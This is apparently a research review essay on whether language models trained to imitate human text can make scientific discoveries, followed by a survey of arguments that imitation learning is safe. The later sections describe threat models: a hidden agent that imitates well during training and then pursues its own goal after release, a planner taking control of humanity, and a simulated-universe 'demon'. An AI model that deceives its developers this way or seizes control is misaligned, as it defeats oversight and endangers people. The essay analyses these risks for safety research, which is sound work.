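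The trained model also improved on papers from 2025 (71.7 to 83.1 percent) and at predicting which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference had the higher review scores (76.8 to 88.5 percent). It still improved when the two papers shared an author and period, or closely matched in topic, so simple cues are a less likely explanation here than for journal tiers. But the main comparison was with other models, not scientists. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was already right 81.6 percent of the time, a difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 from the trained model.

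Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Tong and colleagues agree that citations are imperfect and can miss papers whose influence comes late. Both answer keys record how a scientific community responded to a paper and don't directly measure whether it was right.

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas, using a citation-trained judge as the reward. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of the original model 81.5 percent of the time. With an untrained judge as the reward, the figure was 73.0 percent, so most of the improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

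*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) asked eight models which follow-up to a piece of research they would pursue. The models often had a consistent preference for a different direction from the one the authors recommended. This leaves a similar gap, because we can't say whose choice was better without doing the research.

### When experiments supply the answers

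*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions against the actual results of experiments. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience, changing the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract. A model's choice was the version to which it gave the higher average probability per token.

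The models were right 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66.2 percent when only the people who rated themselves most expert on each question were counted. Base models did better than versions trained to hold conversations, so this ability came from predicting text. Further training on articles from 100 neuroscience journals improved one model by 3 percent. This is the best evidence here that imitating the scientific literature can produce better judgment than the average scientist's, though it doesn't establish whether the models would beat a panel.

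The team found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The team also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items, and it too beat the experts. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they were using the rest of the abstract and not just spotting clumsy edits.

However, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at this test. They had evidently learned useful patterns, but a high score doesn't show that a model reasons about the brain as a neuroscientist would. The answer key also depends partly on the institution, because it contains results that a journal chose to publish. A model that had learned which results get published would have an advantage even if those results were wrong.

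Results were less impressive on a harder test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and some questions required a number or a written answer. Models from around the end of 2025 got 14 to 26 percent right, and human experts got about 20 percent. The experts were much better at knowing which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20 percent however confident they were.

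Luo and colleagues had found that the models' confidence did track their accuracy. The two teams measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Luo and colleagues calculated it from the models' probabilities, as the study of journal tiers did, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to report it. A model's probabilities may contain information about its reliability that its reported confidence leaves out.

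Two studies tested judgment about AI research against experimental results. In one, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a language-model system and researchers in the relevant areas judged 45 pairs of competing ideas. The system chose the more successful idea 64.4 percent of the time, while a majority vote of five researchers did so 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, raises the human figure to 60.0 percent, just two pairs behind the system.

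*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The model decides what to try, a separate coding model runs it, and the score depends on how well the final result works. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt at each task with less than half the computing time on average, a 2.3-fold advantage (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At least two experts attempted each task, so the best attempt is a higher standard than a typical researcher's, but a larger group might have set a higher one still.

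The frontier models that scored close to chance at predicting journal tiers were older than Opus 5.5, so we can't compare the two results directly. Even so, the results suggest that a model could be poor at guessing where a paper will appear and still be good at choosing experiments. Frontier models are also trained with a great deal of RL, so their success on these tasks doesn't show that imitating published papers would have been enough.

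## Is there a limit to what finished human work can teach?

A published paper records the result of research but leaves out most of the work behind it. The authors may have tried ten approaches before one succeeded, argued for months about what their data meant, and learned a new method. Readers see the approach that worked, often written up as if it had been the plan all along. Most institutional outputs have the same gap, because editing and selection mostly remove things. They remove many of the losing arguments from a committee's report and the versions of a program that crashed.

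More data of the same kind can't fill some of these gaps. Suppose researchers in a field try a method 100 times, it works 30 times, and they publish only the successes. A model that reads all 30 papers can't tell this field from one where people tried the method 30 times and it always worked. It can learn how to write up a success, but not how often the method fails, what the early signs of failure are or when to give up. Sampling at low temperature doesn't help, because the papers leave out the failures.

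Training data does include some unfinished work. Programmers discuss their bugs in public, Wikipedia keeps its old versions and discussion pages, and some journals publish their referees' reports. But people never write down most of what they think while working.

### Putting the process back

Developers can try to reconstruct the missing steps. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus did this for programming in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024). Their tool deletes a finished program piece by piece, using an error checker to keep each shorter version free of obvious mistakes. Reversing the deletions gives a series of edits that builds the program. Small models fine-tuned on these edits wrote more varied programs than models fine-tuned on the finished code. Given 50 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test, they also solved about 20 percentage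 points more of the problems.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025), Ruan, Band and colleagues reconstructed thoughts instead of edits. They treated a web page as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. They had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, write out reasoning that could have led to passages of mathematical text, then trained a model with about a billion parameters on both the passages and the reasoning. The smaller model scored 25.4 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7 percent after training on the same amount of raw text. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge, but the smaller model also improved over several rounds when it wrote the missing reasoning itself.

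These are large gains, but neither method recovers what people did. Programmers don't write code by reversing deletions, and the reasoning is a model's prediction of what a writer might have thought. Spelling out the steps probably makes a text easier to learn from, even if its writer didn't take them. But it can't supply the 70 failures in the example above, because the published papers don't record them.

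### Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

Even a complete record of the process might not be enough. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. People have this ability, but most current AI systems don't. If you explain something to a language model in one conversation, it will usually have forgotten the explanation by the next.

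In March 2026, an AI safety researcher argued in an online forum that a model cannot acquire this ability by imitation. The argument starts with a program that learns to play the video game Breakout. It begins with random weights (the parameters of its network) and changes them as it plays until it is an expert. A second model watches the whole process and learns to predict every move. Its developers then freeze its weights, as developers normally do when they release a language model.

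The second model may well play like an expert, but the researcher doubts that it would keep improving as the original program would if left running. To do so, it would have to predict what the program would do after millions more changes to its weights, each building on the last. It would have to make this prediction without changing its own weights, using only what fits in its context window, the stretch of text or moves it can take into account at once. The researcher says the only practical way to find out what those changes lead to is to make them, which means running the original learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

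This claim is about practical systems. An ideal imitator that could search every possible computer program would find the Breakout program's learning rule and run it. Real training only adjusts the weights of one network of limited size to find those that come closest to reproducing the behaviour in the data.

The argument applies to people too. A model can imitate Joe as he is today or after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because plenty of people have written at both levels. But according to the researcher, it cannot imitate the process of learning well enough to spend years building a field that nobody has written about.

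### The missing linear algebra

The researcher illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window. Could the model answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly, and take the subject further?

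The researcher strongly predicts that it could not. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, a person must know how to multiply a matrix by a vector, and before that, what a matrix is. A student learns these ideas over weeks or months, and each one changes the student's brain in a way that makes the next easier. The model's weights do not change as it reads. Every time it produces a token, it has to work through the whole chain of ideas again, in only as many steps as its network has layers.

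The researcher adds that giving the model the notes of the mathematicians who invented matrices would not help either. If so, training on drafts and failed attempts would teach a model more about existing fields, but not how to create a new one.

### Notes and stored activations

One participant in the discussion replied that a model does not have to understand everything in a single pass, because it can write notes. Each token becomes input for the next, so the model can work out what a matrix is, write itself a suitable explanation, and build on that. A model with 80 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs 800,000 layers of computation one after another.

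The model also keeps some of its earlier work. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which store activations (the results of their internal calculations) for each token and use them when producing later ones. The participant argued that it makes little difference in principle whether the information used to produce the next token comes from the weights or from these stored activations. After a good explanation of matrices, the activations could contain a compact representation of the idea, which the model could then use much as it uses something it learned in training.

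The difficulty is that a layer can't consult everything. The fifth layer, for example, can use only what the first four layers made of earlier tokens. The conclusions that the top layers reached can get back to the bottom only through the tokens that the model wrote. If it has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each one carries at most

log₂(32,000) ≈ 15 bits

so 10,000 tokens of notes carry less than 19 kilobytes. That is enough for a good explanation, since textbooks also consist of words. But the model already had textbooks. The researcher's answer is that notes are just more textbook, and a model that can't follow the original in one pass won't follow its own notes either.

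I don't think the argument proves that the notes must fail. A model might find an explanation that its own early layers can use quickly, even if a textbook written for people does not contain one. Whether it can do this for a subject as deep as linear algebra is an empirical question. But the reply offers only limited support for imitation. The participant who made it agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, doubted that training on text would produce the ability, and thought that RL could, though inefficiently.

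Other participants objected that the problem lies in transformers, not imitation. A network that updated its own weights or a large internal memory as it worked might also learn to imitate how people learn. One participant tried this on a small scale with a network that carries a memory from step to step. It learned to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 rounds, but the network kept learning successfully up to round 100. The rule requires little more than counting and averaging, so the result shows that this kind of imitation is possible, but not that it would work for mathematics.

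The researcher suggested a better test. Developers would stop recording the Breakout program well before it finished improving, train an imitator on the recording, and see whether the imitator eventually played better than anything in the recording. Reaching the program's best level faster than the program did would not count, because the imitator could have learned the winning strategy without learning how to discover one. The researcher knew of no study in which an imitator had passed this test.

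Developers could also let a model study a subject in context, then train it on the notes it wrote. This would change the weights, so the model would keep what it had learned. But someone or something would have to separate the good notes from the bad. If the standard is whether the notes lead to correct answers, the model is no longer learning only by imitation.

### Models with no knowledge of the future

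Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, but several teams have trained models only on text written before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on Polish models trained on text from before 1918, explains that such a model has no later knowledge to suppress, unlike a modern model playing a Victorian. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a modern model did, though its writing was less coherent.

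The closest experiment to the missing linear algebra used computer programming. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The researchers gave models of this kind a few example programs in Python and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of the problems, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

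Changing the right sign suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is still far from learning to program, and models trained on the modern web did much better. The result fits the researcher's prediction only loosely, because the models saw a few examples and no textbook, and they were small by current standards. Levine and colleagues found that larger training runs improved the results slowly but steadily, so the failure may not be permanent.

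Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he now expects AGI within two to three years.

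Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models would fail to discover general relativity. Zahavy distinguishes three ways of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its starting assumptions because the deductions had to begin from them. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone supplied those assumptions, but says that it has no mechanism for inventing them.

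However, a model trained on everything written up to the 1911 cutoff would already have some of the ideas it needed. By then, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over small regions, and had used it to predict that gravity bends light. The model would still have to take the very large step to curved spacetime.

Early attempts at such tests have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a report in Nature on several of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and described to it experiments that later led to modern physics. When given the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. In most of its other answers, the model imitated the language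 of physics without understanding the problem, even after Hla gave it the lift thought experiment that had helped Einstein think about gravity.

Even the good answer is not clear evidence about imitation. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* shows that Hla also used RL to train versions of the model to reason about observations that contradict the physics of their time. Someone who knew which observations had led to new physics chose them, whereas Einstein's contemporaries had to work out which of many unexplained results were worth pursuing.

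These models are also so weak that we can learn little about imitation in general from their failures. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and compares it with other models on multiple-choice tests. The table gives scores on easy school science questions, most of which have four options.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Correct |
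|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of these questions are unfair to a model from 1913 because they use modern language or later knowledge. But a system that gets fewer than half of them right has little chance of discovering general relativity, however its developers train it.

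The shortage of old text is a large part of the problem. TypewriterLM's training set has 54 billion tokens, less than a hundredth the size of Olmo 3's main mix. Almost 98 percent of it comes from one collection of library books, and only 0.13 percent comes from scientific papers. It is also in English, while much of the physics that Einstein read and wrote was in German. Scanning adds errors too. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

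A success would also need checking, because later facts get into the data through misdated texts, new introductions and editors' footnotes. The talkie model has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its training text should end in 1930. If a model like this produced Einstein's equations, the first step would be to check its training data for misdated physics books.

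A model can also make good predictions without finding the law behind them, as in Cunningham's example of the astronomical records. Zhang describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues gave a model data from simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the team looked for the law of gravity it was using, they found a different, incorrect law for each system.

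### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that the way past these limits is to stop relying on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that AI is approaching the limit of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science. New theorems and technologies lie beyond what people now understand, so existing data cannot contain them. A model that imitates people also picks up their mistaken assumptions. If it were trained on the thinking of 300 years ago, it might reason about every physical problem in Newton's terms, and it would need to test its ideas against the world to find out where they fail.

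Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through RL, with the proof checker supplying the reward.

The argument for a limit is strongest where the answer depends on facts nobody has observed. Reading can't reveal the result of an experiment that could equally well have gone either way. The argument is weaker in mathematics, because a theorem missing from the literature can still follow from results already in it. Some open problems may only require combining known results in a longer chain.

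In 2026, AI systems solved well-known open problems in mathematics. In May, one disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance. The system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions as it worked, rather than only searching by brute force. Mullainathan also said that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature and made no sudden leap like Einstein's.

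This is enough to reject the idea that AI in general cannot go beyond what people have written. The literature evidently contained more than its readers had learned from it. The same evidence also counts against the strongest version of the claim that language models cannot form new concepts, although a small abstraction within one proof is much less than a new field.

But these results, like those on choosing experiments, may come largely from RL. Mathematics suits RL unusually well because a program can check a formal proof. A model can make millions of attempts and learn from all of them, including the kinds of failures that published papers leave out. It could easily have learned when to abandon an approach, for example, from this practice and not from anything it read.

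RL might also add less than it seems to, because it may mainly make a model more likely to use methods it had already learned from people. To test this, researchers could give a base model the same open problems, let it make thousands of attempts, and have a program check every proof. If a few attempts succeeded, a model trained only by imitation could already find the proof, and RL only made it more likely to do so. The base model would have to be trained on human writing alone, because one like Olmo 3, which was also trained on other AI models' reasoning, may have learned the results of RL by imitation.

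## Why is imitating humans thought to be safe?

Imitation may be a poor way to make new discoveries, but some researchers think it is an unusually safe way to build advanced AI. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give a short argument with three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction.
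2. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
3. A highly advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They conclude that such an imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. They think RL agents that plan over the long term could, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. The argument covers only extinction. A good imitator could still lie or give bad medical advice, because people do.

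The first premise conflates what people can do with what they want to do. A critic in an online discussion pointed out that no human has controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do with that much power. A defender replied that people usually gain power gradually, care less about gaining more once they have a lot, and would hardly ever choose an outcome that killed their own families. The claim about extinction seems secure, at least for individuals as opposed to institutions, but the claim about control is less so. An imitator that outperforms everyone it learned from may have options that none of them had, which would leave it no human behaviour to copy. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, the 2019 proposal to record people at work and train a model on the recordings, similarly worried that humans may not be safe in extreme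 or unusual circumstances.

Most of the paper answers six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In most of these arguments, part of the imitator has its own goal and takes control of the output.

### Does a predictor need goals?

Some people wanted to build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions and so supposedly needs no goals. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what information to gather and which problem-solving strategies to use, and a process powerful enough to do this well is dangerous if it doesn't share our values. Cohen and Hutter restate this argument as it applies to AIs that imitate humans. Some part of the program must decide what to pay attention to if the program is to predict people well. That part's goal is accurate prediction, and it could predict more accurately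 if it first took control of humanity and used all available resources.

Cohen and Hutter's reply depends on how this part of the program would represent the effects of its own choices. In a simple account, a choice changes a calculation that ends with a prediction. In a more complicated one, the choice also changes the state of a machine on Earth, which could affect people. Both accounts fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect on the outside world until it finishes. But the complicated account needs extra rules to connect every possible choice, including those never made, to the state of one particular machine. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect the program to use the simple account, which would give it no reason to look for ways to affect the world.

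This simple account is convincing for a model that reads some text and predicts the next word. It is less convincing for an AI agent that searches the web and runs programs before giving its final answer, because the agent's choices have visible effects outside the computation while it is still working.

In 2023 Yudkowsky made a related argument about imitators, that a system that can simulate a person planning how to reach a goal must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter spell out how this would lead to catastrophe, with the planner finding that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its goals.

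They answer that human planning is a bit lazy and uses limited resources, so simulating it doesn't require a perfect planner. A plan also does nothing until something carries it out. Suppose a planning routine works out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and moving money. It returns a list of emails and payments, but no factory starts work unless something sends them. A predictor can't send them on its own, but it can once a developer connects it to an email account and a bank account. Safety then depends on whether a person would have made that plan.

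### Learning the wrong lesson from people

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, also notes that human decisions involve planning, but sees the risk in copying that planning inexactly. People plan only so far ahead. A model that learned from their decisions might learn to plan without learning this limit, since planning with no limit is arguably simpler to describe. If it were organising a conference, such a model might try to control anything that could interfere, where a person would just book a room and a caterer. Krueger is unsure how serious this risk is, since small errors in imitation may be harmless and developers could restrict models to rule out such planning.

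Cohen and Hutter argue that a model trained to imitate humans is unlikely to learn to plan without limits, because its predictions have to fit all its data. People in the data who organize a conference don't take over the world to make sure it happens, so unlimited planning predicts their behavior badly. A model could plan without limits in a few contexts and act like a human everywhere else, but this is more complicated than always acting like a human. A system clever enough to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from optimal planning.

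In an earlier online exchange, Krueger called a version of this reply very good but doubted that it was decisive, because a neural network may learn in stages. It might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. This matters little if developers don't let the model act until training is finished. But training could end before the model has learned every limit, and the limits it is most likely to miss are those that rarely show up in human behavior.

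Gwern Branwen's argument comes from a 2022 short story in which a model comes to treat the text it is continuing as the origin story of a superintelligence, and continues it by taking over the world. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the true explanation, that people on Earth wrote the text, will fit better unless a user deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the human author the model imitates doesn't know how to take over the world. If you wrote such a story in a document connected to the internet, your character would not take over anything, and neither would a model imitating you.

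Transcendence weakens this reply, because a model that combines what thousands of authors know might produce a better plan than any of them could. Imitators have not been very good at combining knowledge this way so far, but the reply gets weaker as they improve.

### A demon in the data

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data and prefers the simple ones. Some of these explanations are simulated universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of them. The beings might suspect that a predictor is simulating them and broadcast data in the hope of matching what it is trying to predict. If their data happened to match, the predictor would treat their universe as a plausible source of its data. They could then broadcast a few deliberate, well-timed errors that led people in our world to build an AI serving the beings'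 interests. Cohen and Hutter name this after Descartes, who imagined a demon that faked everything he experienced. Christiano thinks the argument is possibly, but not probably, correct for the systems people will actually build.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the data can be explained without the beings. Suppose the beings decide what to broadcast by picking at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. "A random pick from important, exploitable worlds" would then explain the data just as well without mentioning them, and it is shorter. A common rule for ideal predictors halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit needed to state it. If describing the beings took 20 extra bits, the explanation that includes them would get about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one.

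Nobody knows the actual number of bits, so this reply is a judgment about which explanation is simpler. Cohen and Hutter add that anyone who accepts the argument should also suspect that their own life is being faked by a demon.

### An agent that waits

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, the best-known version of the hidden-optimiser worry. In the case of imitation, training happens to produce a network containing an agent with its own goal. The agent works out that it is in training, that imitating badly would change the network's parameters and perhaps the agent's goal, and that developers will later release the network. It therefore imitates people well until the release, then pursues its own goal. Until then it makes the same predictions as an honest imitator, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish them.

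*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests why training might produce such an agent. Neural networks tend to find solutions that are simple in a certain sense, and accurate prediction may be useful for achieving some very simple goals.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples are about RL, so they show little about imitation. They also object that the agent needs two unusual beliefs, namely that the world will continue after the next adjustment to its parameters and that the later version is itself. Neither belief improves its predictions, so training has no tendency to produce them.

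They also doubt that the agent could protect itself. Some part of the network must predict what a human would do, and during training the agent only has to approve the answer. "A rock could do that," they write. Training would therefore probably replace the agent with something that always approves, or reuse its parameters to improve the predictions. The agent might share its parameters with the part that imitates, but unused abilities tend to fade. A network that learned to identify both pictures and music, for example, would get worse at music if its developers then trained it only on pictures.

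Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Their point about beliefs also seems weaker for language models, whose training text includes long explanations of how developers train and release language models. Predicting that text requires some of this knowledge. An agent inside the model would still have to apply the knowledge to itself, but wouldn't have to discover it.

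### Predictors and imitators

These arguments all depend on what goes on inside a good imitator. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that this process may be nothing like human thought. (GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT.) He was responding to people who believed that a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote the text.

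One example is a list, probably somewhere on the web, that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Its writer might start with 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. A model that reads from left to right gets 10,403 first and has to find the factors. With much longer primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes extremely hard.

More ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write a results section after seeing the experiment's outcome, but the model has to predict the results. An author can spend days on a passage that the model must predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Anyone can make up nonsense words, but predicting the next one would take extraordinary knowledge of the person making them up.

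Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes too. An actress who plays you perfectly has to guess which errors you would make and then perform them, but she isn't as error-prone as you are. Similarly, a model that makes human mistakes may have superhuman ability. He concludes that models trained on such a task are unlikely to end up thinking as humans do.

Even critics of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accept that the training task has no ceiling at human intelligence, but some reject the essay's conclusion about how models think. One objected that human brains also learn by predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison with the brain. In the essay's comments, Yudkowsky agreed that doing the human task perfectly is no easier, and said the essay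 was meant to reject the idea of a ceiling at human intelligence.

We also can't infer much about actual models from how hard a perfect score would be. One reader imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you choose yours. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that.

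A predictor with superhuman abilities might still write only what people would write. Another commenter observed that a text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the model's sources would have written it. This is close to Cohen and Hutter's argument and has the same weak point, which is the assumption that the model does what its developers trained it to do. The hidden-agent arguments dispute that assumption.

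Christiano distinguishes two kinds of imitative system, which makes the dispute easier to test. In the first, the model uses optimisation (a search for whatever achieves some result) to work out what a person will say, perhaps by methods no person uses. In the second, the model optimises by copying the steps of someone solving a problem, so it gets the answer for the same reasons that person would. To see which kind a model is, we could ask it to predict how a news story turns out, first directly and then by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, which people can also read and check.

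Christiano thought the language models of the time mostly worked by copying humans. In his view, an extremely capable model would gain little from following human steps, but AI might transform the world well before then. An opponent expected models to move beyond copying once they could infer facts about human minds from the wider world, for example from how evolution shaped the brain.

Some evidence now exists for each kind. The model that had to combine facts from different experts did much better when it wrote out the intermediate step. But base models identified real neuroscience abstracts more accurately than neuroscientists did, without writing any reasoning, so they were not following a person's steps in writing. Neither result is evidence of hidden goals.

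### How good does the imitation have to be?

Cohen and Hutter's main argument depends on the imitator being accurate even in rare, high-stakes situations. Their reply to Krueger does too, because it works only once the model has learned the limits on human planning. Their reply to Yudkowsky's 2023 argument also depends on this accuracy if the model can act on its plans. The reply to Branwen requires a model that is as ignorant as the author it imitates.

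The other three replies depend on which explanations are simplest and on how training changes a network, so they could hold for a mediocre imitator. But a demon or a waiting agent would imitate perfectly until it chose to stop, so good imitation up to now is no evidence against either.

No real system imitates humans perfectly, and Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how the system approximates human behaviour. One approach is to maximise a rating of how well each action reproduces what a person would do, but this may bring back some of the problems of maximising that imitation was supposed to avoid.

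Small errors can also compound, because one unusual choice may take an imitator into situations that its demonstrator never reached. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite an earlier result in which an imitator that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to T²ε errors on average over a task of T steps. If ε is one in 10,000 and the task has 100 steps, this bound allows one error per task, compared with one per hundred tasks if errors didn't compound.

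Earlier guarantees of this kind also assume that the imitator can start again after a mistake. That isn't always possible. For example, a sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship. Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold without restarts.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that represents how plausible it is. It then makes every decision as follows:

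1. Update the weights. Whenever the demonstrator has acted, models that gave that action a higher probability gain weight relative to the others.
2. Keep the most plausible models. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The developers choose α in advance, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it. Take the action with that probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

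Suppose the demonstrator is an editor deciding what to do with a paper, and three models remain:

| | Accept | Revise | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Model B | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Model C | 55% | 25% | 20% | 100% |
| Imitator acting alone | 50% | 25% | 10% | 85% |

The imitator asks the editor the other 15 percent of the time. If model A is the correct one, the imitator rejects the paper on its own 10 percent of the time, and the editor rejects it in a tenth of the cases where the imitator asks. The total is 11.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the editor alone. In general, if q is the chance of asking and the true model is among those kept, then

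chance of an action with the imitator ≤ (1 + q) × its chance with the demonstrator

This rule also protects against hidden agents. Suppose model C has predicted the editor perfectly for months and now gives a 99 percent probability to deleting every submission. As long as the true model is still on the list, the imitator won't delete anything on its own more often than the editor would, though model C can make it ask more questions.

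The method fails if the true model ever drops off the list. If the true model's starting weight is w, the chance that it always stays is at least 1 − α/w, so α should be much smaller than w. But a small α also makes the imitator more cautious, and the bound on its questions gets worse:

expected sum of q³ over all decisions ≤ number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

Because this sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, though it may never stop. For example, if q were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps, and more after that.

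The main theorem is about bad events. Each step can multiply the probability of a course of events by at most 1 + q, so a limit on questions also limits how far the imitator can drift from the demonstrator. Let S be the right-hand side of the bound above. Suppose a bad event within the first T steps has probability P with the demonstrator in charge and probability p with the imitator in charge and the true model still on the list. A step in the proof then gives

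P ≥ p × e^(−(T²S/p)^(1/3))

If P is zero, p must also be zero. As P approaches zero, so does the highest possible p, but extremely slowly. For example, with two possible actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, S is 504 million. Over 100 steps, the theorem then gives a guarantee only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 1 in 10^7,400. It therefore gives useful protection against things the demonstrator would never do, but at this scale it gives none against accidents that are merely rare.

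In a simulation designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the method worked far better than the theorem guarantees. The demonstrator was a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Each choice had four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and there were 531,441 possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, or roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

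The most demanding assumption is that the list contains a true model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be slightly wrong. They think an approximately correct model might be enough, but they haven't proved it. The theorem about bad events also assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way no matter who takes it. A client who dislikes dealing with machines would violate this assumption. Developers also have to estimate w to choose α, and the paper offers no general method for estimating it.

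To be as inclusive as possible, the list could contain every program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of its input, with shorter programs getting more weight. The method would then be computable in principle but not in practice, because the number of programs doubles with every extra bit of length. The guarantees would also be weaker. If the true model were only 1,000 bits long, its starting weight would be around 1 in 2^1,000, and the limit on questions would have more than 1,200 digits. Watching the demonstrator before acting would help if it quickly ruled out most of the wrong models.

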